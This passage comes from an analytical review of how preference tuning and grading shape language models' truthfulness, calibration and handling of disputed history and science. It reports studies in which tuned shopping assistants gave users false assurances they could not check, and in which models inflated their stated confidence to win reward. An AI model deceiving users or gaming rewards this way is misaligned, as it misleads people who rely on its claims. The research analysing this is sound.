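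The vagueness result is weaker evidence about human preferences than it looks from the numbers. The three judges were the paper's own authors, because the questions were about research on language processing and required specialist knowledge. They knew what they were testing, and specialists have good reason to want details when asking about their own field. Crowdworkers reading about an unfamiliar historical dispute may be more tolerant of a broad overview because they can't tell whether the details in a more specific answer are right. The result shows that reward models can favour vague answers that experts dislike, but not that ordinary raters dislike them too.

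A vague answer has a further advantage on a contested question. A specific claim about Rapa Nui's population may offend raters who believe a different account, while a general remark about complex factors is compatible with every account. A reward model that already favours generality would increase that advantage. The chat model could then give an answer that sounds balanced but leaves out which view the evidence supports.

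### Pleasing users who cannot check

Tuning for approval can make answers falsely definite. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied simulated shopping assistants trained to maximise immediate user satisfaction. The assistant had private information that confirmed a product had the feature the customer wanted, ruled it out, or left it unspecified. The customer could see only the price.

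When Llama-3-8B's information didn't specify whether the product had the feature, claims that the feature was present rose from 20.9% of cases before this training to 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was missing, false assurances rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. More than 80% of the tuned model's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its statements matched those beliefs less closely after the training. The training had mostly changed what the model claimed, with much less effect on what it could recognise as true.

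This is an extreme form of preference tuning, because most developers don't train only for immediate satisfaction, and a shopper usually hopes for one particular answer. The closest parallel on a contested question is a user who makes their own view clear. When the researchers tested the tuned model on political prompts, its use of "weasel words", such as "many experts say" with no experts named, rose by around 9.8%, one of the largest increases they found. The same training can therefore encourage both unfounded certainty and evasive wording, since each helps an answer please someone who can't check it.

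### Truthfulness before and after tuning

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured truthfulness at each stage of training in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answer in each of about 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO.

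The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by a quarter of its original value, averaged over the four models and both methods. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop.

That result leaves the role of preferences unclear. The fine-tuning involved no comparisons, but raters had selected the answers it imitated. In one training example that the researchers considered harmful, the question is which candy sells best in the United States, and the preferred reply is mainly that there is a lot of candy. If raters often rewarded such evasions, imitating their choices could make a model less informative. To test this, the researchers would need to fine-tune another copy on the rejected answers. If its accuracy fell by as much, the cause would be the dataset's overall style or quality rather than the raters' choices.

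Chaduvula and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much newer Qwen2.5-14B. On TruthfulQA questions with a single correct option, it scored 50.0% before further training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 37.1% after supervised fine-tuning. F-DPO raised its score to 58.5%.

Results from larger models suggest the opposite. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports its models' scores after every training stage. The table shows how DPO affected scores on TruthfulQA, MMLU (academic subjects) and PopQA (recall of facts about particular people, places and works).

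| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 46.8 → 56.1 | 65.9 → 68.7 | 29.3 → 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 55.7 → 67.9 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | not reported | 84.4 → 86.6 | 55.7 → 55.4 |

The gain of about 12 points on TruthfulQA at 70B is strong evidence that preference tuning does not always reward familiar falsehoods. The same stage also made the model's answers much more popular, raising its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 26.3% to 49.6%. DPO did not help the models recall more individual facts, and the 70B model scored slightly lower on PopQA. Preference tuning may therefore have made the models better at avoiding familiar falsehoods without adding to their knowledge.

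Model size may not explain the difference, since the 8B model also improved. The preferences may matter more, because GPT-4-class models are probably better than hurried contractors at spotting a well-known misconception, although they could share a mistake that is common in their training text. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format also tests whether a model can recognise the truth, while the earlier finding that OLMo 3 did not improve on TruthfulQA was based on answers it wrote itself.

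A comparison from 2026 also favours preference tuning, but only in small models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues) compared supervised fine-tuning with several preference methods, mainly using LLaMA-7B. On instructions unlike those in the training data, DPO and a related method called KTO did best on factuality, and supervised fine-tuning did worst. However, the judge's definition of factuality included completeness, and the DPO models wrote long answers, so some of their advantage could come from saying more.

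Chaduvula and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and the evidence from much larger models is less direct. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, with DeepSeek V3, which does not. Both models have 671 billion parameters. The researchers used a program called VeriScore to split each answer into claims and search the web for evidence. On all six sets of questions, a smaller share of R1's claims had support, and its answers contained fewer supported facts. GPT-4o still preferred R1's answers on every set. Its preference was strongest for short biographies, where R1 won 60.3% of the comparisons although only 31.8% of its claims had support, compared with 39.8% of V3's.

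These are averages, so they don't show that the less accurate answer won in any particular pair. The two models also differ in more than preference tuning. Still, on these questions, a developer using GPT-4o's verdicts as training data would have favoured the model that got more wrong.

### Improving accuracy without losing detail

Chen and colleagues also tried to train for accuracy directly, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first had the model write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest precision, which is the share of claims that VeriScore could support. Then they trained one copy with DPO on pairs of answers with different precision but similar length. They trained another copy with online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for each.

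The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. Detail is the number of supported claims in an answer, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Detail | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
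| Fine-tuning, then online training | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model's answers more accurate but over 25% less detailed. The easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims. DPO restored the detail, but GPT-4o then preferred the original model's answers most of the time. Only online training improved accuracy, detail and GPT-4o's preference for the answers. It raised precision by 23.1 points and detail by 23%.

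The choice of reward was as important as the method. The full version adds up three parts:

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first part measures precision: an answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.91, and one with 10 out of 20 gets 0.48. The second part rewards detail, and the third uses a model judge to reward relevance and general quality. The successful version in the table set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so it used only precision and the judge's verdict.

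Without the judge, the model was rewarded only for precision and detail, and it learned to pad its answers. It reached the highest precision of all, 74.5%, with 38.3 supported claims per answer, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. The extra claims were true but general, and less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

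Fluency, helpfulness and accuracy can conflict, but a developer doesn't always have to give up one to get another. A preference judge can help detect irrelevance if a separate check rewards accuracy. Too much weight on any one part of the reward brings the conflict back. When the researchers raised λ to 0.1, detail rose to 44.2 supported claims, but the win rate dropped to 45.7%.

All of this evaluation was automatic, and the researchers did not have people check the results because of the cost. VeriScore also depends on web search results, which is a serious weakness on a contested question. Many pages repeat the popular account of Rapa Nui, so VeriScore could find support for claims that specialists now reject. Precision also does not measure what an answer leaves out. An answer could state correctly that the islanders cleared their forest and that early European visitors estimated a small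 population, but never mention the genomes. Both claims would count as supported, and the reader would probably conclude that the islanders had caused a collapse.

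## Why the usual account wins when evidence is thin or disputed, and whether it is right

When few people have written about a question, a popular mistake can survive every stage of a model's training. The usual account could win in five steps:

1. Few texts discuss the question, and most of them give the same account.
2. A base model trained on those texts gives that account most often.
3. Raters can't check the answers, so they judge competing accounts to be about equally good.
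4. Familiarity breaks the tie, and preference tuning amplifies the result.
5. Details drop out of the answer because a general statement is harder to fault.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched OLMo 2's public training data for the titles of systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. Older reviews' titles tended to appear more often, probably because they had had longer to spread across the web. An old medical conclusion can therefore appear more often in training text than the one that replaced it. We can only guess whether the same is true of most historical disputes.

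Base models learn by predicting text, so accounts that are common in their training text are also common in their answers. The claim that raters score competing accounts about equally is mostly an inference. The closest evidence is the experiment in which simulated shoppers, who couldn't check an assistant's claims, gave high ratings to unfounded assurances. Researchers have also measured typicality bias in general preference data and reward models' tendency to favor vague answers to technical questions, but neither result comes from disputes with little evidence.

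The same tuning procedure can entrench a popular account or nearly eliminate it, depending on what the raters know. Suppose a base model gives a popular account in 70% of its answers and a newer one in the rest, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. If raters can't judge either account on its merits, and familiarity leads 55% of them to choose the popular one, the ideal tuned model gives it about 95% of the time. If raters know enough that 60% choose the newer account, the ideal tuned model gives the popular one only about 4% of the time.

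A direct test would show raters a popular account and an up-to-date account of the same obscure event and record which they preferred. The history and science studies below test finished models instead, so they can show whether the usual answer is right, but not which stage of training produced it.

### Politically disputed history

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the 20th and 21st centuries. For each event, they wrote a factual account reflecting mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked models about each event in 11 formats, such as a plain question, a textbook passage and a museum label. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

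The table gives the percentage of answers that the judges did not place closer to the factual account, first for neutral requests and then for requests for the revisionist version.

| Model | Neutral request | Revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

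Given a neutral request, the models usually gave the mainstream account. When they departed from it, they rarely endorsed the revisionist one. The judges sorted the departures into four groups: outright endorsement, omission or softening of the worst facts, false balance, and mostly factual answers with minor faults. For GPT-4.1-mini, omission or softening made up 54.5% of the departures, false balance 28.5%, minor faults 16.2% and endorsement 0.8%. Roughly 6% of all its answers omitted or softened the worst facts, 3% gave false balance and 0.1% endorsed the revisionist account. Grok-3-mini gave false balance more often, in 44.7% of its departures, or just under 5% of all its answers.

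Softened wording can mislead even when every sentence is true. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". The chain predicts this kind of general wording, but the study can't show that raters' preferences caused it. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the highest rates, while fact checks and textbook passages had some of the lowest. Some of the softening may therefore come from brevity or genre conventions. The false-balance group also includes answers to requests for opposing arguments, so it overstates how often models presented a false dispute without being asked.

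None of the four groups is specifically for invented answers. One prompt asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, the year a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals. A model invented a dam burst that killed hundreds of people. This matches neither the factual account nor the revisionist one, in which the accident was minor. The low rate of endorsement therefore doesn't show that invention was equally rare.

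The results by country offer some support for the idea that thin documentation does harm. Rates were 11.4% for Germany and 12.2% for Russia, whose Nazi and Stalinist crimes have been written about extensively, and above 35% for Iran, Estonia, Guinea and Croatia. But Iran's figure comes from a single event, and the United Kingdom, which is well documented, had a rate of 22.7%. Ortu and colleagues suggest that scarce English-language sources may explain part of the pattern, but they did not measure how much text existed about each event.

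No historians helped write the accounts or judge the answers. In a check of 30 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time. The three judges agreed much less often on the type of departure than on whether there was one, so the split between softening and false balance is less certain than the overall rates.

### A different centre in each language

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, and collected about 76,000 answers. For example, many countries credit the Italian Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russia honours Alexander Popov. The table shows how often answers named a claimant when the question was in the language associated with that person's claim, and when it was in another language.

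| Claimant | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |

The study counted which claimants each answer named, so an answer that mentioned Popov only to favour Marconi still counted for Popov. Even so, a Russian speaker is much more likely than an English speaker to learn that Popov has a claim. The most famous English-speaking claimants appear in every language, while whether lesser-known rivals appear depends more on which language the user asks in.

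Most answers acknowledged a dispute. Only 4.6% named one person as the inventor and left out every rival, but this rose to 23.6% for insulin and 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket. Both have a dominant English-language claimant, Frederick Banting and Robert Goddard respectively, with less famous rivals. Answers gave a single name 11.2% of the time when the question was "Who invented X?" and 3.1% when it named two candidates, so users who already know about a dispute are more likely to be told about it.

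One result complicates the idea that the most common account wins. Adjusting for the length of a person's Wikipedia article in each language barely reduced the language effect, although a considerable reduction would be expected if the amount of text about that person explained the effect. Guey and colleagues point out that Wikipedia, much of which is translated, is a crude stand-in for all the text in a language. How prominently texts present a claimant may matter as well as how many mention them.

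Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, found a similar pattern in verdicts. They gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian, and required a yes or no answer. Answers in all four languages nearly always agreed on whether Romanian lands had been part of the Ottoman Empire to some degree, and on whether the Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. But answers in Hungarian matched the overall majority only 38% of the time on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, and answers in Russian matched it 31% of the time on whether the Roman-era population and its culture persisted after Rome withdrew from the province of Dacia.

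The majority in that study came from the models' own answers, so an answer that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. The forced choice may also have exaggerated small differences. But the claim about Transylvania is as true or false in Hungarian as in Romanian, apart from some room for interpretation in the word "predominantly". If a model's verdict changes with the language, at least one version is wrong or overconfident.

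The models were also less consistent than central tendency would suggest. Each answered the same question four times, and in 19% to 25% of cases, depending on the language, the four answers were not all the same. Requiring a yes or no rules out a middle answer, so some models may be choosing almost at random.

A chat model therefore has several usual accounts, roughly one for each large body of text it learned from. These accounts overlap where the record is well established and differ where national histories disagree. A user who asks in only one language has no way of noticing that the model has others.

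### When expert opinion has changed

Medicine allows a cleaner test than history because official bodies publish dated revisions of their advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. The choices for each question were the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

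GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% of the time and one of the two other wrong answers 2.9% of the time. About five in six of its wrong choices were therefore the outdated recommendation. This is consistent with old text keeping its influence, although GPT-5 still chose the current advice far more often. The models didn't simply know the old advice better, because they were only about a quarter to a half as accurate when asked what an earlier guideline had recommended as they were on current guidelines.

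Accuracy also fell gradually for more recent guidelines, rather than dropping at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because fewer people have had time to cite them. Their explanation fits the first two steps of the chain, although they did not count how many texts mention each guideline.

Vladika and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. Eight models classified each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence, and they gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would give the outdated verdict a third of the time, and it would score about as well as the models did against the newest verdicts. The models' answers therefore seem to reflect little information about either verdict, rather than recall of the outdated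 one.

Training text that mentions older reviews more often does not automatically lead a model to favor outdated answers. OLMo 2, the model trained on such text, had the lowest share of outdated answers, at 32.0%, and scored slightly better against the newest verdicts than against the old ones.

Giving a model the new evidence helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but its answer fully reflected the revision in only 77.9%.

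In Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model and the one the researchers examined most closely, only 5.9% of answers retained outdated content, while 41.5% failed to reflect the revision fully. Common faults included leaving out a condition, such as which patients the advice applied to, and misstating the strength of the recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. A model can therefore lose details even when it has the right text and no popular account is competing with it.

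Archaeology has no official guidelines and weaker evidence. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, had GPT-3.5 write 200 descriptions of a day in a Neanderthal's life. They used a neural network to compare these descriptions with abstracts of 2,063 scholarly works published between 1923 and 2023. The years with the most similar abstracts averaged to the early 1960s.

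That date should be treated with caution because it is an average of the 20 closest years, and 20 years chosen at random from the same set would probably average somewhere in the 1970s or early 1980s. A short story about hunting and campfires may also resemble older abstracts simply because newer ones discuss genomes. The texts themselves are more informative. Their Neanderthals used only stone, hide and wood, and tended fires but never made them. Archaeologists now accept that Neanderthals used bone tools and have found evidence that they used fibres. As in the medical tests, the main fault was omission. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so newer models may do better.

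### Counting papers does not settle a consensus

Where experts disagree, even a model that had read every paper would need a rule for combining their findings. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rule matters in high-temperature superconductivity. Physicists have argued for decades about why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that the conventional theory can't explain.

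The researchers began with about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and kept the most cited tenth from each year. A language model then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine possible mechanisms. About 5,400 papers supported at least one. Adding up the scores gives one version of the consensus, but the total gives more weight to whatever physicists have written about most, including the cuprates, the most heavily studied family of materials.

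They then multiplied each paper's score by its number of citations and by the average, over the techniques it used, of

exp(−0.05 × age of the technique in years)

A paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as an otherwise identical one with 100. A ten-year-old technique gets a weight of 0.61 and a 40-year-old one gets 0.14, so the newer technique counts about four and a half times as much.

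In the reweighted consensus on cuprates, support grew for explanations involving waves in the density of electric charge. For elemental superconductors, such as lead, support fell for the conventional explanation, in which vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. Physicists regard that explanation as well established for these materials, so the drop shows that a rule that rewards novelty can make a settled question look open.

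Cheng and colleagues stress that how often or how visibly a claim appears in the literature doesn't determine whether it is true. They supplied the papers their model used, so the study doesn't show what a chat model would answer by default. A chat model's training also weights the literature, though nobody chose the weights for this purpose. A claim repeated on thousands of web pages has many chances to influence the model, while a decisive experiment behind a paywall may have few.

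### Sweeping claims

General wording can be too sweeping as well as vague. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most" to limit it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions on five-point scales. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generic claims differed from those of laypeople.

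| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

On both scales, the experts were the most cautious, followed by laypeople and then the models. The models also rated cautiously worded claims as more credible than laypeople did, so they may give higher ratings in general rather than favor generics in particular.

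A separate question offered four ways to report a treatment's success in a single study. Among people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the unqualified version, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often with the explanation that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's, so not all chat models share this preference.

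A model with ChatGPT-5's preference could present thin evidence as settled fact. It might report a study of a few skeletons as "Neanderthals did X", without mentioning that they came from a single site. This is a guess, because the research on that preference tested only psychology and biomedicine. But the missing qualifiers would resemble the conditions left out of the medical answers.

### Settled science and users who doubt it

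The usual account is most reliable where the mainstream view dominates online text. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins and four co-authors put 11 basic questions about two areas of physics to ChatGPT 5.1. Two physicists found its answers largely correct. The researchers attribute this to the dominance of mainstream science in online text about technical subjects.

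They then gave the same model ten papers of fringe physics and told it to treat them as authoritative. It gave fringe answers, and the non-physicists on the team could not have told these from the earlier ones without help. The model's earlier agreement with the experts evidently depended on which texts it used.

Models also did poorly on unusual questions. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up a supposed observation of a neutron star with ten times the mass of the Sun. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about two and a half Suns, but only one or two of the models flagged the error. Far fewer pages discuss this mistake than explain what gravitational waves are.

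A model that gives the mainstream view by default might still abandon it when a user expresses doubt. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and were worded as if from a user who was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the answers used phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented two sides as equal.

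None of the three models resorted to false balance on climate change, the main test. Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen also asserted the consensus more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Cheon suggests that Mistral's steadiness was partly accidental. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could tell sceptical prompts from neutral ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral.

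There were exceptions. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly less assertive when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, Llama's statements of fact weakened while its corrections of myths grew firmer, and Qwen weakened more than Llama overall. The results come from small models and rely heavily on counting phrases, which can miss a change in meaning.

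In the history study, false balance appeared in answers to neutral requests, but on climate change even strong doubt did not produce it. One likely reason is that a great deal of text on the web states the scientific consensus on climate change and answers the standard objections to it. A model would have much less text like this to draw on for many lesser-known disputed events.

### When the most common account is a good guess

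Agreement among many texts is good evidence under the same conditions as a vote among raters. If 101 writers each investigate a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose 60 of the 101 copied their answer from one book, which also had a 60% chance of being right. The book's answer is always the majority answer, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. Counting only the 41 independent writers would raise that to about 90%. If popular accounts of Rapa Nui's collapse mostly derive from a few books, the number of accounts is little evidence of whether the collapse happened. None of the studies above measured how much a model's usual answer depends on copied sources, so the size of this problem is unknown.

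Writers' independence doesn't help if the same evidence misleads them all. If each writer had a 40% chance of being right instead of 60%, the majority of 101 writers would be right only about 2% of the time. The early European headcounts on Rapa Nui could have misled writers in this way, since a small population in the 1700s looks like the aftermath of a crash even if the population had never been large.

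Most texts on a subject can still support a theory long after experts have rejected it. If 20 texts a year supported the theory for 30 years, and 20 a year have rejected it since, it will take 30 years for the two totals to be equal. Medical guidelines probably avoid the worst of this because an official body announces each change and other sites repeat it, which may be why GPT-5 did fairly well on them. No official body announces changes in what experts think about Easter Island.

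Where the facts are settled, the most common account is usually safe to give, and the greater risk is an answer that presents two sides as if the question were open. Every sentence in such an answer can accurately report what somebody believes, and the answer can still misrepresent the state of the evidence. Counting sources can't prevent this, because almost any claim has some texts on each side, so the model would have to judge how strong each side's evidence is.

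## Whether a middle answer expresses calibrated uncertainty

When a model answers "historians disagree", the phrase may accurately reflect weak evidence, or the model may attach it to every dispute. Telling which requires answers to many questions, because a calibrated model is more confident on the kinds of questions where the leading account proves right more often.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

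Calibration compares stated confidence with results. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the traditional example of a weather forecaster. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

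sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

A score of zero is perfect. The Brier score works on individual answers instead of groups. It is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConfidenceBench*, a model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it really assigns, so exaggeration and false modesty both cost it points.

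Suppose a model answers many questions that each have two competing accounts, and the leading account proves right 70% of the time. The model could assert that account flatly, say that it could be either, or give it a probability of about 70%:

| Answer | Probability given to the leading account | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "It could be either" | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
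| "About 70%" | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

The last score comes from 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7². On these questions, saying "it could be either" is better than flatly asserting one answer, but it still leaves out useful information.

Now suppose the questions are of two kinds. On half of them the evidence is good and the leading account is right 90% of the time, while on the rest it is right only 50% of the time. A model that always gives the leading account a 70% chance still has a calibration error of zero, because that account is right 70% of the time overall, and its Brier score is still 0.21. A model that gives 90% on the first kind and 50% on the second also has a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score is 0.17.

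Uniform hedging can pass a calibration test and still tell the reader nothing about the particular question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a system that guesses at random between two answers and always claims 50% confidence, which gives it a perfect calibration error. Llama 2's many "both" answers on ConflictingQA could be uninformative in the same way.

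### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

Balanced prose often fails to distinguish three numbers that can be very different: the share of people who hold a view, the share of a model's answers that state it, and the probability that it is true.

Suppose 61 specialists accept an account and 40 reject it, and that the account had an even chance of being true before anyone studied it. If each specialist investigated it independently with a 60% chance of being right, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to the power of 21, or about 5,000 to 1. If instead each side took its view from a single book, and the two books are equally reliable, the odds are even. "Most specialists accept this, but many disagree" would be accurate in both cases.

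How often a model gives an answer is no better as a guide to uncertainty. If preference tuning turns a 60–40 split among raters into an answer the model gives 98% of the time, that does not mean the answer has a 98% chance of being true, or that the model would put the chance that high if asked.

On a question of values, such as the one about car-free streets, the user may not need a probability. Describing a disagreement over values as uncertainty wrongly suggests that more research would end it.

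### Training that raises confidence

Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. They explain that in base-model training, the loss on each piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If a model gave too much probability to a whole class of statements, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove such errors.

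This makes the model match its training text. On an exam question, that is nearly the same as matching the truth, because most texts give the right answer, but it may not be on a question about Rapa Nui.

A calibrated base model will also make things up. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate will be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong. Thinly documented events contain many such arbitrary details.

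Preference tuning also biases models toward stating high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while their preference-tuned versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, gave mostly high ratings.

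To find out why, the researchers took existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and added confidence scores at random. They had reward models compare two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. A chat model trained against such a reward model can raise its reward by stating higher confidence without becoming more accurate.

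Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (c − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer with its confidence rating removed, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the recent average, claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, the same claim costs 0.8, and admitting to only 10% confidence would have earned 0.8.

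Both remedies reduced calibration error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B while keeping accuracy about as high as under standard PPO. On a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model lowered Llama's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Neither remedy needs an answer key, which makes them easier to apply, but they use raters' approval as a stand-in for truth. If raters prefer the popular account of a disputed event, these methods would train the model to be confident in that account.

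Overconfidence also appears when a program, rather than a rater, checks the answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on a competition paper during training. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

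The reward in such training is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. Adding a calibration term to the same reward helps, but Ma and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy. They argue that confidence and correctness tend to rise together, so an update that makes correct answers more likely also makes the model more confident. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence, which conflicts with improving its accuracy.

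One training method has the model state its confidence after it finishes reasoning, and rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. The confidence target depends partly on how often a batch of attempts at the same problem succeeded. If three of eight attempts are correct, the success rate is about 38%, which is a steadier signal than marking each attempt right or wrong. Average calibration error on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy matched that of standard training. The method needs a program that can mark every attempt, so nobody could apply it directly to a historical controversy.

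### Why guessing pays

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models, and most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that under such grading abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The exception, WildBench, may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing made-up claims.

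They propose telling the model in each question how confident it needs to be. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. An account with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.4 points at the lowest of these thresholds and −0.2 at the middle one, so the model should give it in the first case and abstain in the second. By asking the same questions at several thresholds, a tester can find out roughly how confident a model is without ever asking for a number.

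Kalai and colleagues want to build these thresholds into the main benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence if every other test still rewarded bluffing. They also accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. This matters for contested questions, where a user usually needs to know which account is more likely and why, and "I don't know" leaves both out.

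Right-or-wrong grading explains overconfidence better than two-sided answers. But one model can have both habits, because different parts of its training reward them. Grading against an answer key rewards a definite guess about a date, while a rater who compares two essays on a political controversy may prefer the balanced one. Neither reward necessarily depends on how strong the evidence is. So the model could be too sure about an obscure birthday and noncommittal about a dispute that the evidence has nearly settled.

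### Rewarding "I don't know"

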